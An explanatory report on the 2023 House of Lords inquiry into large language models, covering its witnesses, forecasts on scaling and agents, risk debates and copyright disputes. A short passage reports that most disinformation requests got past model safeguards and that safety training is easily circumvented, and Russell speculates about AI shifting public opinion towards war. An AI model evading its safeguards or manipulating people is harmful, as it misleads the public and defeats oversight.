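# The House of Lords inquiry into large language models, 2023: its questions, witnesses and evidence

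## How the inquiry was set up, what it asked and who answered

On 7 July 2023 the Communications and Digital Committee of the House of Lords, the second chamber of the UK Parliament, opened an inquiry into large language models, the kind of artificial intelligence (AI) behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The committee wanted to know what the UK should do about these models over the next one to three years. It heard 41 witnesses in 13 public sessions between 12 September and 28 November 2023 and published its findings in *Large language models and generative AI* on 2 February 2024.

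A select committee is a cross-party group of members of one House that investigates a subject, takes evidence and makes recommendations. It cannot make law, and ministers need not accept its advice, but it can press them publicly for an answer. The government responded to this inquiry on 2 May 2024, according to the timetable in UK Parliament's *Large language models*, and the full House debated the findings on 21 November 2024 (Hansard, *Large Language Models and Generative AI*, 2024). The Lords appoint this committee "to consider the media, digital and the creative industries", which partly explains why copyright took up so much of an inquiry into software.

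### Language models and the White Paper

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that predicts text. Its developers first collect a huge amount of writing, often with web crawlers (programs that copy pages from the internet). In pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a passage, and the training software adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make later predictions more accurate. Developers may then fine-tune the model for particular tasks by training it on narrower material. When a user types a question, the model produces a likely next fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the step until it has a reply.

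At the first hearing, Ben Brooks of Stability AI, a UK-based developer, said that large language models are trained on hundreds of billions or trillions of words (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). He added that the model is only one component of a product such as a chatbot.

This procedure does not include a check for truth. The committee attributed "hallucinations", invented answers that sound right, partly to LLMs' reliance on probability and plausibility. In *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) for 21 November, Jonas Andrulis, founder of the German developer Aleph Alpha, said the systems contradict themselves "because they are not built as truth machines". Developers also cannot always trace how an input led to an output, which is why LLMs are often called black boxes.

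Neil Lawrence, professor of machine learning at Cambridge, disliked the term "artificial intelligence". He told the first hearing that people associate computers with logic and so expect a talking computer to be correct, but it makes mistakes that come from the human data behind it. He preferred the term "human analogue machine", and compared LLMs with the MONIAC, which modelled the British economy using water flowing between tanks to represent money moving between sectors.

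The inquiry examined the policy in the AI White Paper, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published in March 2023. The government proposed that existing regulators use their existing powers to apply five common principles within their own fields, with no new AI law or AI regulator. The principles were safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and the ability to contest a decision. Inside Global Tech's *UK House of Lords Announces Inquiry into Large Language Models* (2023) noted that regulators had already begun to put the approach into practice. A complaint about personal data in a chatbot's training material would go to the Information Commissioner's Office, and a concern about market power to the Competition and Markets Authority. Government teams, called the "central functions", would monitor risks across AI as a whole and support the regulators. LLMs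 are difficult for such a scheme because one model can be used in a bank, a school and a newsroom at once.

### The launch and the call for evidence

In the launch notice, *How will AI large language models shape the future* (2023), Baroness Stowell of Beeston, the Conservative peer who chaired the committee, spoke of "enormous and unprecedented opportunities" and of the need to know who would hold power as the models spread. She also warned against letting "the most scary of predictions about the potential future power of AI" distract from pressing concerns. In a Lords speech on 24 July, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *11 Baroness Stowell of Beeston debates*, she said the committee would try to separate hype from reality and would not be taken in by either the technology firms' rosy outlook or talk of civilisation's collapse. She also said it was convenient for "the big tech bros" that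 so few people understood what was going on.

Nearly seven months later, the committee made much the same point in its report, that worries about existential risk, meaning a global threat to human life, "must not distract policymakers from more immediate priorities". The chair had chosen this emphasis before any witness spoke, though in the same launch statement she cautioned against jumping to conclusions amid the hype. The timing doesn't make the emphasis wrong, but it is relevant to weighing which witnesses the committee found persuasive.

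The committee chose LLMs rather than AI in general partly because ChatGPT had just made them famous. It also wanted a specific subject, and AI was a "massive topic", as Stowell told the first hearing. The committee's report called LLMs "a comparatively contained case study" of the issues raised by generative AI, the wider family of systems that produce text, images or other media. Stowell hoped the result would serve as a model for how government could approach other parts of AI.

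The call for evidence, a published list of questions that anyone could answer in writing, opened with a page of background. It cited an estimate by the bank Goldman Sachs that generative AI could add $7 trillion to the world economy over ten years and expose 300 million jobs to automation. Six numbered questions followed under three headings, summarised below.

*Capabilities and trends*

1. How will LLMs develop over the next three years? (a) Since forecasts here are so uncertain, what would give people a better understanding of the likely paths, and more confidence in them?
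2. What are the greatest opportunities and risks over the same period? (a) How should one think about risk in this setting?

*Domestic regulation*

3. How well do the White Paper and other government policies deal with LLMs, and do LLMs need rules of their own? (a) What follows if open-source models, which others can download and alter, proliferate?
4. Do UK regulators have the expertise and resources to respond? If not, what should be done?
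5. What options exist, regulatory or otherwise, for dealing with the risks and making the most of the opportunities? (a) How would they work in practice, and what stands in their way? (b) At which stage of a system's life does intervention do most good? (c) What can be done about unintended consequences?

*International context*

6. How does the UK's approach compare with others, notably those of the EU, the US and China? (a) How far does strategic rivalry between states bear on the way LLMs should be regulated? (b) How likely are countries' rules to diverge, and what would happen if they did?

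Two footnotes narrowed the inquiry's scope. The committee would look at wider generative AI "in less depth". On regulators, it would concentrate on the four members of the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, through which they coordinate their work: Ofcom (communications), the Competition and Markets Authority, the Information Commissioner's Office and the Financial Conduct Authority. The committee did not keep strictly to the second limit, as Stowell wrote to ten regulators on 14 September, including those for medicines, exams and solicitors.

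None of the six questions mentions copyright, but rightsholders evidently raised it anyway. The background page has one sentence on the subject, about uncertain intellectual property rights in training data. Stowell had spoken more openly about it in July, when she told the Lords that the creative industries, especially news publishers, were worried "with good reason".

### Members, adviser and visits

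The committee had 13 members: Baronesses Featherstone, Fraser of Craigmaddie, Harding of Winscombe, Healy of Primrose Hill, Stowell and Wheatcroft; Lords Foster of Bath, Griffiths of Burry Port, Hall of Birkenhead, Kamall, Lipsey and Young of Norwood Green; and the Bishop of Leeds. Three staff supported them. Some members declared interests involving organisations that gave evidence. Baroness Wheatcroft chaired the appointments and oversight committee of the Financial Times, and Lord Kamall was an unpaid member of the Startup Coalition's advisory board. Both organisations sent submissions.

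The committee appointed Michael Wooldridge, professor of computer science at Oxford, to give technical advice. He was also director of foundational AI research at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. This posed a difficulty because the institute supplied two of the 41 witnesses and a written submission, and the inquiry was considering the institute's role in national policy. As safeguards, Wooldridge agreed with the institute that he would not disclose information about the inquiry and that, while it lasted, he would do no policy influence work on its core topics. The committee said he gave mainly technical advice and made declarations throughout. He also declared a place on the scientific advisory board of Mind Foundry, a company that submitted written evidence, but the safeguards set out in the report concern only the Turing Institute.

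The deadline for written evidence was 5 September, which gave people sixty days over the summer to respond. The committee accepted some late submissions. Carnegie UK (2023), a foundation that works on digital regulation, began its submission by apologising for lateness, and the Advertising Association (2023) responded on 12 September; both are in the published list. Submissions are numbered up to LLM0120, and the committee counted more than 900 pages.

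The committee made two visits after its last hearing. On 5 December nine members went to the London offices of Intuit, an American business software firm, and met small business owners who used AI to speed up rote work. Participants saw LLMs as just the latest in a series of AI developments. On 12 December the committee watched Google's health team demonstrate its LLM tools, then went to University College London (UCL) to talk to researchers and founders of spin-out companies.

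Members visiting UCL heard that channelling public money for AI doctorates mainly through dedicated training centres was reducing the number of relevant places and hurting universities with a good record of commercial work. This influenced the committee's recommendations, which included a review of how UK Research and Innovation, the national funding body, allocates that money.

### The hearings

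The committee held 13 sessions over nine days. Session 6, on foreign regulation, took place on Tuesday 24 October (transcript, 2023), and session 7, on copyright and data protection, on Tuesday 7 November (transcript, 2023). In the table, the themes of sessions 2 to 5 and session 9 are based on the witnesses' fields; the others come from the committee's announcements and opening remarks.

| Session | Date (2023) | Questions | Witnesses | Theme |
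|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 Sept | Q1–11 | Ian Hogarth (Frontier AI Taskforce), Jean Innes (Alan Turing Institute), Neil Lawrence (Cambridge), Ben Brooks (Stability AI) | What LLMs are, likely trends, the government's role |
| 2 | 19 Sept | Q12–20 | Peter Waggett (IBM), Zoë Webster (BT), Francesco Marconi (Applied XL), Nathan Benaich (Air Street Capital) | Commercial development, use and investment |
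| 3 | 19 Sept | Q21–28 | Stuart Russell (Berkeley), Phil Blunsom (Cohere), Lyric Jain (Logically), Chris Anley (NCC Group) | AI research, disinformation, cyber security |
| 4 | 17 Oct | Q29–36 | Wendy Hall (Southampton), Muffy Calder (Glasgow), Jeremy Silver (Digital Catapult) | UK research and innovation |
| 5 | 17 Oct | Q37–45 | Florian Ostmann (Alan Turing Institute), Michael Birtwistle (Ada Lovelace Institute), Katherine Holden (techUK) | AI governance and law |
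| 6 | 24 Oct | Q46–50 | Anu Bradford (Columbia), Mark MacCarthy (Georgetown), Paul Triolo (Center for Strategic and International Studies) | Regulation in the EU, US and China |
| 7 | 7 Nov | Q51–63 | Dan Conway (Publishers Association), Arnav Joshi (Clifford Chance), Richard Mollet (RELX), Hayleigh Bosher (Brunel) | Copyright and data protection |
| 8 | 8 Nov | Q64–72 | Moez Draief (Mozilla.ai), Irene Solaiman (Hugging Face), John McDermid (York), Adriano Koshiyama (Holistic AI) | Open and closed models, safety tests, audits |
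| 9 | 14 Nov | Q73–82 | Owen Larter (Microsoft), Rob Sherman (Meta) | Large technology firms |
| 10 | 21 Nov | Q83–94 | Hayley Fletcher (Competition and Markets Authority), Yih-Choung Teh (Ofcom), Stephen Almond (Information Commissioner's Office), Anna Boaden (Equality and Human Rights Commission) | Regulators' powers and capacity |
| 11 | 21 Nov | Q95–111 | Jonas Andrulis (Aleph Alpha), Zoubin Ghahramani (Google DeepMind) | Leading AI laboratories |
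| 12 | 28 Nov | Q112–129 | Angela McLean (Government Chief Scientific Adviser) | The government's approach |
| 13 | 28 Nov | Q130–145 | Viscount Camrose (Minister for AI), Lizzie Greenhalgh and Sam Cannicott (DSIT) | The government's approach |

The Frontier AI Taskforce, which Hogarth chaired, was a government unit set up that year to study advanced AI.

### Who answered, and who did not

Companies supplied 17 of the 41 witnesses, counting one investor and one law firm. Ten were academics or came from the Turing Institute, and nine spoke for government or regulators. Of the other five, two came from trade associations and one each from an innovation agency, an American think tank and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society. The Ada Lovelace Institute's witness came closest to representing civil society.

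On the day of the 21 November hearings, Careful Industries, a research consultancy that had sent written evidence, complained about the scant representation of civil society. In *AI for Public and Planetary Benefit*, it called this "deeply disappointing" and pointed to existing expertise on how LLMs affect welfare claims, immigration decisions and work. The complaint is fair for the oral hearings. Stowell's July list of the people she meant to hear from included big platforms, start-ups, academics, regulators and institutions abroad, but did not mention civil society groups.

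The written evidence came from a wider range of contributors. In the count below, each LLM number in the report's list of witnesses is one submission, so a joint paper by several academics counts once and an organisation that wrote twice counts twice.

| Type of sender | Submissions |
|---|---|
| Publishers, news groups, artists' bodies and other rightsholders | 28 |
| Universities, academics and research institutes | 21 |
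| Other companies | 18 |
| Regulators | 14 |
| Civil society groups and think tanks | 11 |
| AI developers | 6 |
| Other trade bodies | 6 |
| Learned societies and standards bodies | 6 |
| Government and other public bodies | 6 |
| Individuals | 3 |

The total is 119 because LLM0012 is missing from the list. The Ada Lovelace Institute is listed as a source of written evidence but has no number, so it is not included. Some of the sorting is a matter of judgement. For example, RELX publishes journals and legal information but also builds AI tools for its customers; it is counted here as a rightsholder. Ten of the 14 submissions from regulators were replies to Stowell's letters.

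Rightsholders were the largest group, with 28 submissions from 27 bodies (the Publishers Association wrote twice). These made up nearly a quarter of the total, although the call for evidence contained no questions addressed directly to rightsholders. The number shows how well organised and how worried the creative industries were, but it is a poor measure of how many independent opinions the committee received, because memberships overlap. For example, at the copyright hearing, which had no AI developer on the panel, Mollet said that Elsevier, RELX's academic publishing business, belonged to the Publishers Association, whose chief executive was also on the panel.

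The six developers that submitted written evidence were Google (jointly with Google DeepMind), Hugging Face, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. Anthropic is not listed as a witness for oral or written evidence, although its model Claude appears in the report among examples of what LLMs could do. Of the four regulators the committee had singled out, only the Financial Conduct Authority gave written evidence but no oral evidence.

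On Friday 17 November the committee announced, in *Lords Committee to quiz OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Aleph Alpha* (2023), that Sandro Gianella, head of European policy and partnerships at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, would appear the following Tuesday. That day OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and the company was in turmoil for the next few days. The session on 21 November opened with two witnesses instead of three. Stowell told viewers that nobody from OpenAI was available, for reasons she thought "apparent to all of us" but did not state. An hour earlier, the Bishop of Leeds had asked the regulators about events at the company over "the last 48 hours".

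Stowell said she expected OpenAI to honour its commitment to the committee, and the company did so in writing. It sent five pages of answers, dated 5 December, on future models, catastrophic risk, regulation and copyright (OpenAI, 2023). The hearings had ended a week earlier, so members could not question the company in public about these answers, including its statement that leading models could not be trained without copyrighted material.

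## What witnesses expected of the technology and its risks

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee asked for predictions in the first two questions of its call for evidence. At the first hearing, Lord Hall of Birkenhead asked more bluntly what was hype and what was reality.

Neil Lawrence, who called LLMs "human analogue machines", would not make a forecast. He thought the nearest historical comparison was the invention of writing, and had brought a 3D-printed copy of a cuneiform tablet, a record of corn yields that he likened to a spreadsheet. He said accountants invented writing and poets took it up later, and that computing had reached a similar moment, with software engineers still controlling it as scribes had controlled writing. He described a good outcome, in which a car parts manufacturer in Rotherham could use the new tools, and a bad one, in which it was shut out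 while hostile groups used them. He said it was not yet clear whether anyone could fix hallucination.

### Bigger models and smaller ones

Forced to choose, Ian Hogarth called LLMs underhyped. He started from "The Bitter Lesson", an essay by the machine learning researcher Richard Sutton, which argues that in the long run only the use of more computing power matters. Hogarth said developers had increased the computing power behind a given model 100 million-fold in a decade and might increase it by as much as another million-fold in the next. He expected money to drive this growth, as investment in companies trying to build superintelligent AI had risen from $20 million to $20 billion in ten years. He added that exponential growth always surprises people because they don't think in exponentials.

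Growth in training computing has so far kept up with Hogarth's forecast of six orders of magnitude in ten years, which is about fourfold a year. *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026 by Epoch AI, a research group that also sent evidence to the inquiry, puts the growth for leading language models at fivefold a year since 2020. That average includes years before Hogarth spoke, but the pace seems to have been similar afterwards. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ elementary calculations to train, and that Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, took 4.6 × 10²⁶, about 22 times as many. Spending has grown too. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023.

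Nobody can judge the ten-year figure before 2033, but there are reasons to doubt it. Longer training runs account for about a third of the scaling since 2018, and Epoch AI expects them to reach their economic limit of about nine months around 2027. The top laboratories have also been expanding their computing power faster than the world's total has grown. Epoch AI argues that the supply of new chips will constrain them more directly once they hold a much larger share of that total. The computing power of chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If the computing power used for training grew only at that rate for ten years, it would increase by four orders of magnitude rather than six.

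Hogarth said that GPT-4 was the only model of its scale when OpenAI trained it, and forecast that there would probably be ten by the middle of 2024. He was almost certainly right, and probably too cautious. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* counts more than 30 by June 2025, with about two announced each month during 2024, which implies a dozen in the first half of that year. Epoch's threshold is 10²⁵ calculations, about half its estimate for GPT-4, so a count of only those models that matched GPT-4 would be lower. Hogarth also said that more than 100 models must already match the older GPT-3. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reported at least 324 models above roughly that level by May 2025.

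Ben Brooks of Stability AI thought this "arms race" drew attention away from developments that would matter at least as much for the economy. GPT-4 had cost about $100 million to develop, which few firms could afford. But small firms could now adapt a ready-made base model to one task, and some models were small enough to train on a desktop computer or run on a phone. His company had adapted Meta's Llama 2 within days, and users had downloaded the result about 300,000 times in a month. Stability AI's business depended on this approach, so his employer needed his prediction to come true. He admitted that adoption had barely begun and that nobody had found the "killer use case".

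In its report, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee accepted forecasts that models would get bigger and that smaller ones would become attractive alternatives. It also compared the likely effects of LLMs to those of the internet. The large developers later built small models themselves. OpenAI, for example, released "mini" versions of its later models that Epoch AI believes fall below the scale of GPT-4.

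### What businesses expected

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee spent most of its second session on opportunities, and the claims it heard from business were fairly modest. Zoë Webster said BT was testing LLMs as aids for its programmers and recording how many lines of suggested code they accepted. Acceptance was high, and she thought this supported other evidence of a productivity gain of at least 20% to 30%. BT's count is weaker evidence of such a gain than it sounds, because it shows that programmers found the code usable but does not measure the time they saved. They also still had to check every line.

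Lord Young of Norwood Green, who had worked for BT, asked about the company's plan to replace about 10,000 jobs. Webster answered that the change would run to 2030, that the technology was "not magic" and that most staff would work alongside it. She also expected new jobs, such as prompt engineer, a specialist in wording requests to an LLM.

Peter Waggett of IBM expected the largest gains in science. He said researchers could no longer keep up with the papers in their fields, and that a model that processed those papers could shorten the search for new drugs and materials. Francesco Marconi, whose company Applied XL uses AI in journalism, told Lord Lipsey he hoped there would still be journalists in five or ten years. He thought jobs involving summarising and repackaging were most at risk, and that readers would come to expect news in conversational form. LLMs could not yet do the reporting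 because their training data stopped at a cut-off date and they got facts wrong. Marconi favoured retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system takes its facts from a trusted database and the model only turns them into prose.

Nathan Benaich, an investor in AI start-ups, was more pessimistic about Britain. He said that over about four years investors had put $6 billion into generative AI companies in San Francisco and $365 million into those in London. He called this a 20-fold difference, though his figures make it about 16-fold. He also thought old public systems would hold the technology back, and compared updating them to modernising a castle. He recalled that DeepMind had set out to transform the National Health Service (NHS) with AI, and a couple of years later had produced a task management app for clinicians, because the infrastructure could not support anything more ambitious.

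The UK has not closed this gap. In April 2026, the chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee told witnesses that the country's AI computing capacity was growing but remained well behind that of the US and China (*Oral evidence*, 2026). Even so, by September 2025 Epoch AI had recorded 41 large models from the UK, close to the EU's 45, although US developers had built more than half of the world's total.

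### Tools, agents and reasoning

On 21 November the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee asked Google DeepMind and Aleph Alpha about trends in the technology. Zoubin Ghahramani of Google DeepMind expected models to handle images, audio, video and software as well as text. He also expected developers to produce families of models, from small ones that keep private data on a phone to very large ones on servers. Jonas Andrulis of Aleph Alpha agreed and added that models would learn to operate other software. He said much of the improvement would come from the systems developers built around the models, especially agents, which use a model to carry out a task over many steps.

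Andrulis was right about agents. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for 18 November 2026 reports that computing capacity for running them grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. He was less successful on reasoning. He told the committee that LLMs gave the impression of reasoning but could not themselves reason. Ten months later OpenAI released the first "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this feature. Whether "reasoning" is the right word is still debatable, but Brooks had made the better practical forecast in September 2023, when he said models would reason with increasing accuracy.

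Andrulis and Ghahramani broadly agreed about hallucination. Andrulis said developers could train a model to answer "I don't know", but he called this a bit of a hack. Ghahramani had found that larger models hallucinate slightly less, but he did not think size would solve the problem. He preferred to have a second system check a draft against original sources within a few seconds.

Epoch had raised another possible limit in its written evidence. It expected developers to use up the public stock of high-quality text within three years. Ghahramani replied, in effect, that quantity was not the constraint, and he worried more about AI-generated text degrading the web. Training has kept growing since then, whether or not that stock has run out.

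### Blunsom and Russell on existential risk

On 19 September, Stowell of the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee asked Phil Blunsom whether LLMs posed a limited risk or an existential one. Blunsom, an Oxford professor and chief scientist of the developer Cohere, defined existential risk as human extinction and limited risk as anything less. He considered the risk from LLMs limited and did not see a strong existential risk that called for a national response like those to nuclear proliferation or climate change. Cohere sells LLMs, so he had a commercial interest in calling the risk limited, but he also wanted heavy regulation of any use in which a wrong answer could seriously harm someone.

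Stuart Russell, professor of computer science at Berkeley, said he "would not completely disagree" about LLMs as they then existed. In his view, they were not on the direct path to superintelligence (intelligence beyond that of humans), but they were "a piece of the puzzle". He said researchers were still working out how they fitted in, and he thought that finding out would be a very big step towards superintelligent systems. The two professors were fairly close in their views of the 2023 models but differed on how reassuring the models' limits were.

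Russell thought the biggest missing piece was long-term planning in the real world. When Stowell asked him to explain, he began with AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which beats people by looking 60 to 80 moves ahead. A machine that could look as far ahead in the real world might outperform people there too. But a robot has to send its motors a command every millisecond, so looking 70 steps ahead covers less than a tenth of a second, which is too short to plan a walk across a room.

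People avoid the problem through what Russell called hierarchical abstraction. Someone decides to attend a committee meeting, then how to travel there, and finally which foot to move. Each large decision covers thousands of small ones. Russell said nobody knew how to give machines this ability, and that doing so would make AI far more useful and far more dangerous.

His arithmetic depends heavily on the size of a step. A robot's step lasts a millisecond, but an agent working on a computer can search a library or write a program in one step, and 70 of those may amount to a day's work. Language also already contains the hierarchy, since "book the flight" summarises a long list of actions. LLMs might therefore learn to plan usefully on a computer well before robots can do so in a kitchen.

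The growth in computing capacity for agents suggests that people now give models more work of this kind, but it does not show how far ahead an agent can plan. Even if agents planned well on a computer, that would not settle whether a physical robot, Russell's example, could do the same.

Russell said some of his colleagues thought there might be as little as five years to prepare. He was "a little more conservative", but could not say with certainty that there would be more than 20. The five-year period ends in September 2028, so it is too early to judge these estimates. A week earlier, Jean Innes of the Alan Turing Institute had noted that Britain had twelve years between the first birth from in vitro fertilisation, in 1978, and the law that governed it. She did not think Britain would have as long with AI.

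Russell also described dangers that don't require superintelligence. Simple pricing programs in a market can learn to keep prices high together without communicating. He suggested that, in the same way, AI systems that talk to hundreds of millions of people might gradually shift public opinion until countries went to war without knowing why. "It frightened the life out of me," said Lord Griffiths of Burry Port. The pricing result comes from experiments, but the war scenario is speculation, and Russell did not estimate its likelihood.

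### Cyber attacks and disinformation

Baroness Harding of Winscombe brought the panel back to the next three years. Chris Anley, chief scientist of the security company NCC Group, said that his firm saw little or no direct evidence of AI in the attacks it handled. In its wider research, the firm had found anecdotal reports of criminals using AI to write fraudulent emails, build fake websites and clone voices. In NCC Group's own tests, LLMs made an attacker slightly more efficient and capable. He rated the added risk as small to moderate, but worth watching because ransomware had already made attacks so common.

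This was good evidence about September 2023, from a firm that handles real incidents and had no obvious reason to play them down. But it was a measurement, which Anley did not offer as a forecast, and it does not establish any limit on what later models can do.

Lyric Jain, founder of the counter-disinformation company Logically, was more alarmed. For about two years his firm had tracked what looked like the use of LLMs in campaigns by nation states, and it had seen a sharp rise in the previous six months. He said that the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation that interfered in the 2016 US election, had spent $10 million to $20 million on its campaign, and that experts believed someone could repeat it for about $1,000.

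By Jain's own breakdown, a whole campaign would still cost far more than $1,000. He said that 60% to 80% of the original money went on creating messages and testing them on audiences, work that LLMs could now automate. Even if that part became free, between $2 million and $8 million of other costs would remain. The $1,000 figure makes sense only as the price of the material, which is how the committee's report used it. Jain also sells protection against disinformation, though that does not make him wrong that costs are falling.

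He was more accurate about realism. He predicted fakes that even experts would struggle to recognise, and for pictures this has largely come true, at least for the general public. Epoch AI reported on 3 December 2026 that US adults correctly identified AI-generated images from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time, close to chance, compared with 71% for images from early versions of the generator Midjourney.

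His predictions about elections are harder to check. He expected campaigns to discourage voting, give false polling information and then attack the result, and he thought a tool that could run an entire influence campaign from a short instruction might appear within 12 to 18 months. Testing the effect of such campaigns would require evidence of what voters saw and whether they believed it, which can't be inferred from the cost of the material or the realism of the pictures.

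Jain and Russell doubted the safeguards. Jain's company, Logically, had tried a sample of disinformation requests on models that were supposed to refuse them, and 85% of the requests succeeded. Russell said researchers could easily get round safety training that developers added after building a model. He also mentioned American officials' fears about biological weapons.

### What the committee concluded

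The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee used the scale in the government's National Risk Register to compare dangers. It rated the likely near-term security harms, including cyber attacks, terrorism, disinformation and synthetic child abuse images, from "minor" (one to eight deaths, or millions of pounds in damage) to "moderate" (41 to 200 deaths, or hundreds of millions). It agreed with Anley that LLMs would at first make existing crimes easier rather than create new kinds. It added that even modest gains could be damaging against badly prepared targets, citing the 2017 WannaCry attack, which disrupted 30% of NHS trusts and cost £92 million.

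A risk counted as catastrophic if it could cause at least 1,000 UK deaths and tens of billions in damage. The committee considered three routes to such a disaster: a biological or chemical attack, destructive cyber tools, and the failure of infrastructure that had come to depend on a model. It thought a disaster on this scale unlikely within three years but did not rule one out, particularly as more capable models arrived. It was also concerned that there were no agreed warning signs. Andrulis had told members that models had already done things some of the best researchers had thought impossible.

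The committee was much firmer on existential risk. It was "almost certain" that no such risk would materialise within three years and thought this highly likely to hold for a decade. It called wider concerns "exaggerated". *AI and the Future of Britain*, published by Air Street Press, part of Benaich's investment firm, welcomed the report as a call to reject "the safety panic". That reading omits the committee's demand for immediate attention to catastrophic risk.

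The committee was somewhat more confident than its evidence justified when it called the chance of extinction remote. Its summary of Russell's testimony repeated his remark about 20 years but omitted the five years that some of his colleagues feared. It also cited surveys that gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2035. Human-level AI is not the same as extinction, so the surveys do not contradict the committee, but they give some reason to doubt its judgement.

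No LLM has caused a disaster on the catastrophic scale in the UK, although the committee's three-year forecast, counted from the report's publication, runs until February 2027. This only weakly supports the forecast, because such a disaster would probably not have happened yet whether its odds were one in ten or one in a thousand. The committee also judged the models of early 2024, before reasoning models and the growth in agents. Its ten-year forecast on existential risk runs to 2034.

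## Disputes over copyright and open models

Witnesses' commercial interests conflicted most directly over whether developers may train models on other people's work without permission and whether they should let the public download the finished models. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee took a firm position on copyright and a cautious one on open models.

### What training copies

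Copyright lets the owner of a work decide who may copy it, and developers normally copy works when they download, store and process them for training. Dan Conway, chief executive of the Publishers Association, told the committee that developers were infringing copyright "on an absolutely massive scale" when they collected, stored and handled books. Hayleigh Bosher, who teaches intellectual property law at Brunel and said she represented neither side, agreed that developers needed a licence.

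At the committee's first hearing, Neil Lawrence said that copyright law distinguishes reading, which anyone may do, from copying, and that language models had left this distinction "absolutely in tatters". When Baroness Harding raised this with the copyright panel, Bosher rejected the comparison with human reading. She said people read a book to enjoy it, whereas a company processes it to build a product. Purpose alone can't settle the matter, since a barrister also reads textbooks to make money. Conway made the stronger point that the developer's computers physically make copies.

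Ben Brooks of Stability AI stressed that a trained model does not store its data, although it can sometimes reproduce passages that appeared too often in training. His point is relevant to whether the finished model contains a copy, but it does not answer Conway's complaint about the copies that developers make beforehand.

UK law allows some temporary copying if the copy has no independent economic significance. The original can be valuable; otherwise a web browser could not briefly store a newspaper's page. Conway, who represented a £7 billion industry, thought developers could not rely on this exception because he mistakenly believed it required the original work to have no economic value. He may still be right that they cannot rely on it, because it covers only transient or incidental copies and a developer can keep a training dataset for years.

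A separate exception covers text and data mining, the automated copying and analysis of large bodies of material, but only for non-commercial research. Richard Mollet of RELX, which publishes and builds AI tools, said commercial firms therefore needed permission. In the EU, a commercial firm may mine material unless the owner has expressly reserved the right, and Mollet thought this worked "tolerably well". American developers rely on fair use, a doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying. Bosher doubted that it clearly covered training, since the question was already before the US courts.

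The panel's evidence was strongest on copying within the UK. Lord Foster of Bath asked which country's law would apply if a firm trained a model in America and another adapted it in Britain. Bosher said that people can generally sue where the harm occurs, and Baroness Stowell asked her to send a fuller answer in writing. This gap was important because most of the leading developers were American.

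### The developers' case

Brooks called training an acceptable and beneficial use of existing data, and believed fair use protected it in the US. He argued that large, varied datasets also make models safer and less biased. Stability AI had trained its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on 2 billion pictures from the public internet. Creators had since sent it about 165 million requests to leave work out, which it was honouring in later training. The requests equalled about 8% of the number of pictures, but this figure does not show how many other owners would have objected had they known they could.

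OpenAI said in its *written evidence (LLM0113)* that it would be "impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted materials", because copyright covers almost everything people write, including blog posts and scraps of code. It said a model trained only on books and drawings more than a century old might be an interesting experiment, but would not meet people's needs. The company also said it believed that copyright law does not forbid training.

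OpenAI's claim that developers cannot train models without copyrighted works is plausible, but it does not show that they need to use those works without permission. Copyrighted material can be licensed. Wikipedia's text, for example, is under copyright, but anyone may reuse it on certain conditions. OpenAI itself listed licensed information among its three sources of training data, along with public web pages and material from users and trainers, and it already had a deal with the Associated Press.

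On 14 November Lord Foster asked Microsoft and Meta whether a firm that trains a commercial model on copyrighted work should pay for it. Rob Sherman of Meta said he was not the right person to say whether Meta had used such work. Owen Larter of Microsoft pointed to copyright exceptions in the EU and Japan and wanted the UK to clarify that it had one too. He also cited Microsoft's promise to take on the legal risk if its Copilot tools produced infringing content for a customer. Foster replied that this dealt with what a model produces rather than how a firm trains it. He repeated his question but did not get a yes or no. Lord Griffiths of Burry Port, who has to negotiate payment when he quotes other authors in his own books, thought "common decency" was relevant.

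Developers preferred opt-outs. A website's owner can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers to stay away, and Google had extended this so that owners could refuse AI training specifically. The method takes little effort and works across billions of pages. However, it gives control to the owner of the site, who may not own the works on it. Conway said developers had used Books3, a database of 120,000 pirated titles, and a novelist cannot put an opt-out file on a pirate's website. Jonas Andrulis of Aleph Alpha gave a more innocent example, in which someone sends friends a passage from Harry Potter in an online chat.

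An opt-out can also come after a model has been trained. Zoubin Ghahramani of Google DeepMind told the committee that developers could not yet completely remove the effect of one piece of data from a trained model, although they could exclude it from the next. Arnav Joshi, a data protection lawyer at Clifford Chance, said the same limit applied when people wanted their personal data corrected or erased. He had seen no widespread breach of privacy law, and said developers could filter a model's answers in the meantime. The Bishop of Leeds was not convinced. He said his son's friends had once altered his own Wikipedia entry, and people still accused him of things that weren't true.

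### What payment would do

Parliament can change the law, so the economic question remains open whatever the law now says. Brooks warned that without clear and practical rules AI investment would go "across the Channel or across the pond". Larter feared that if data became too hard to obtain, only very large companies could train models. Sherman opposed making developers reach separate deals with every owner, or pay for content that had no economic value to them. In contrast, the Society of Authors told the inquiry that AI systems "would simply collapse" without original talent, according to a speech in Hansard.

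Sherman and the Society of Authors could both be right. Removing one novel from trillions of words of training data would barely change a model, so a developer has little reason to pay the novelist, though removing all novels might do serious damage. Authors who bargain individually therefore get very little, even if their work is valuable as a whole.

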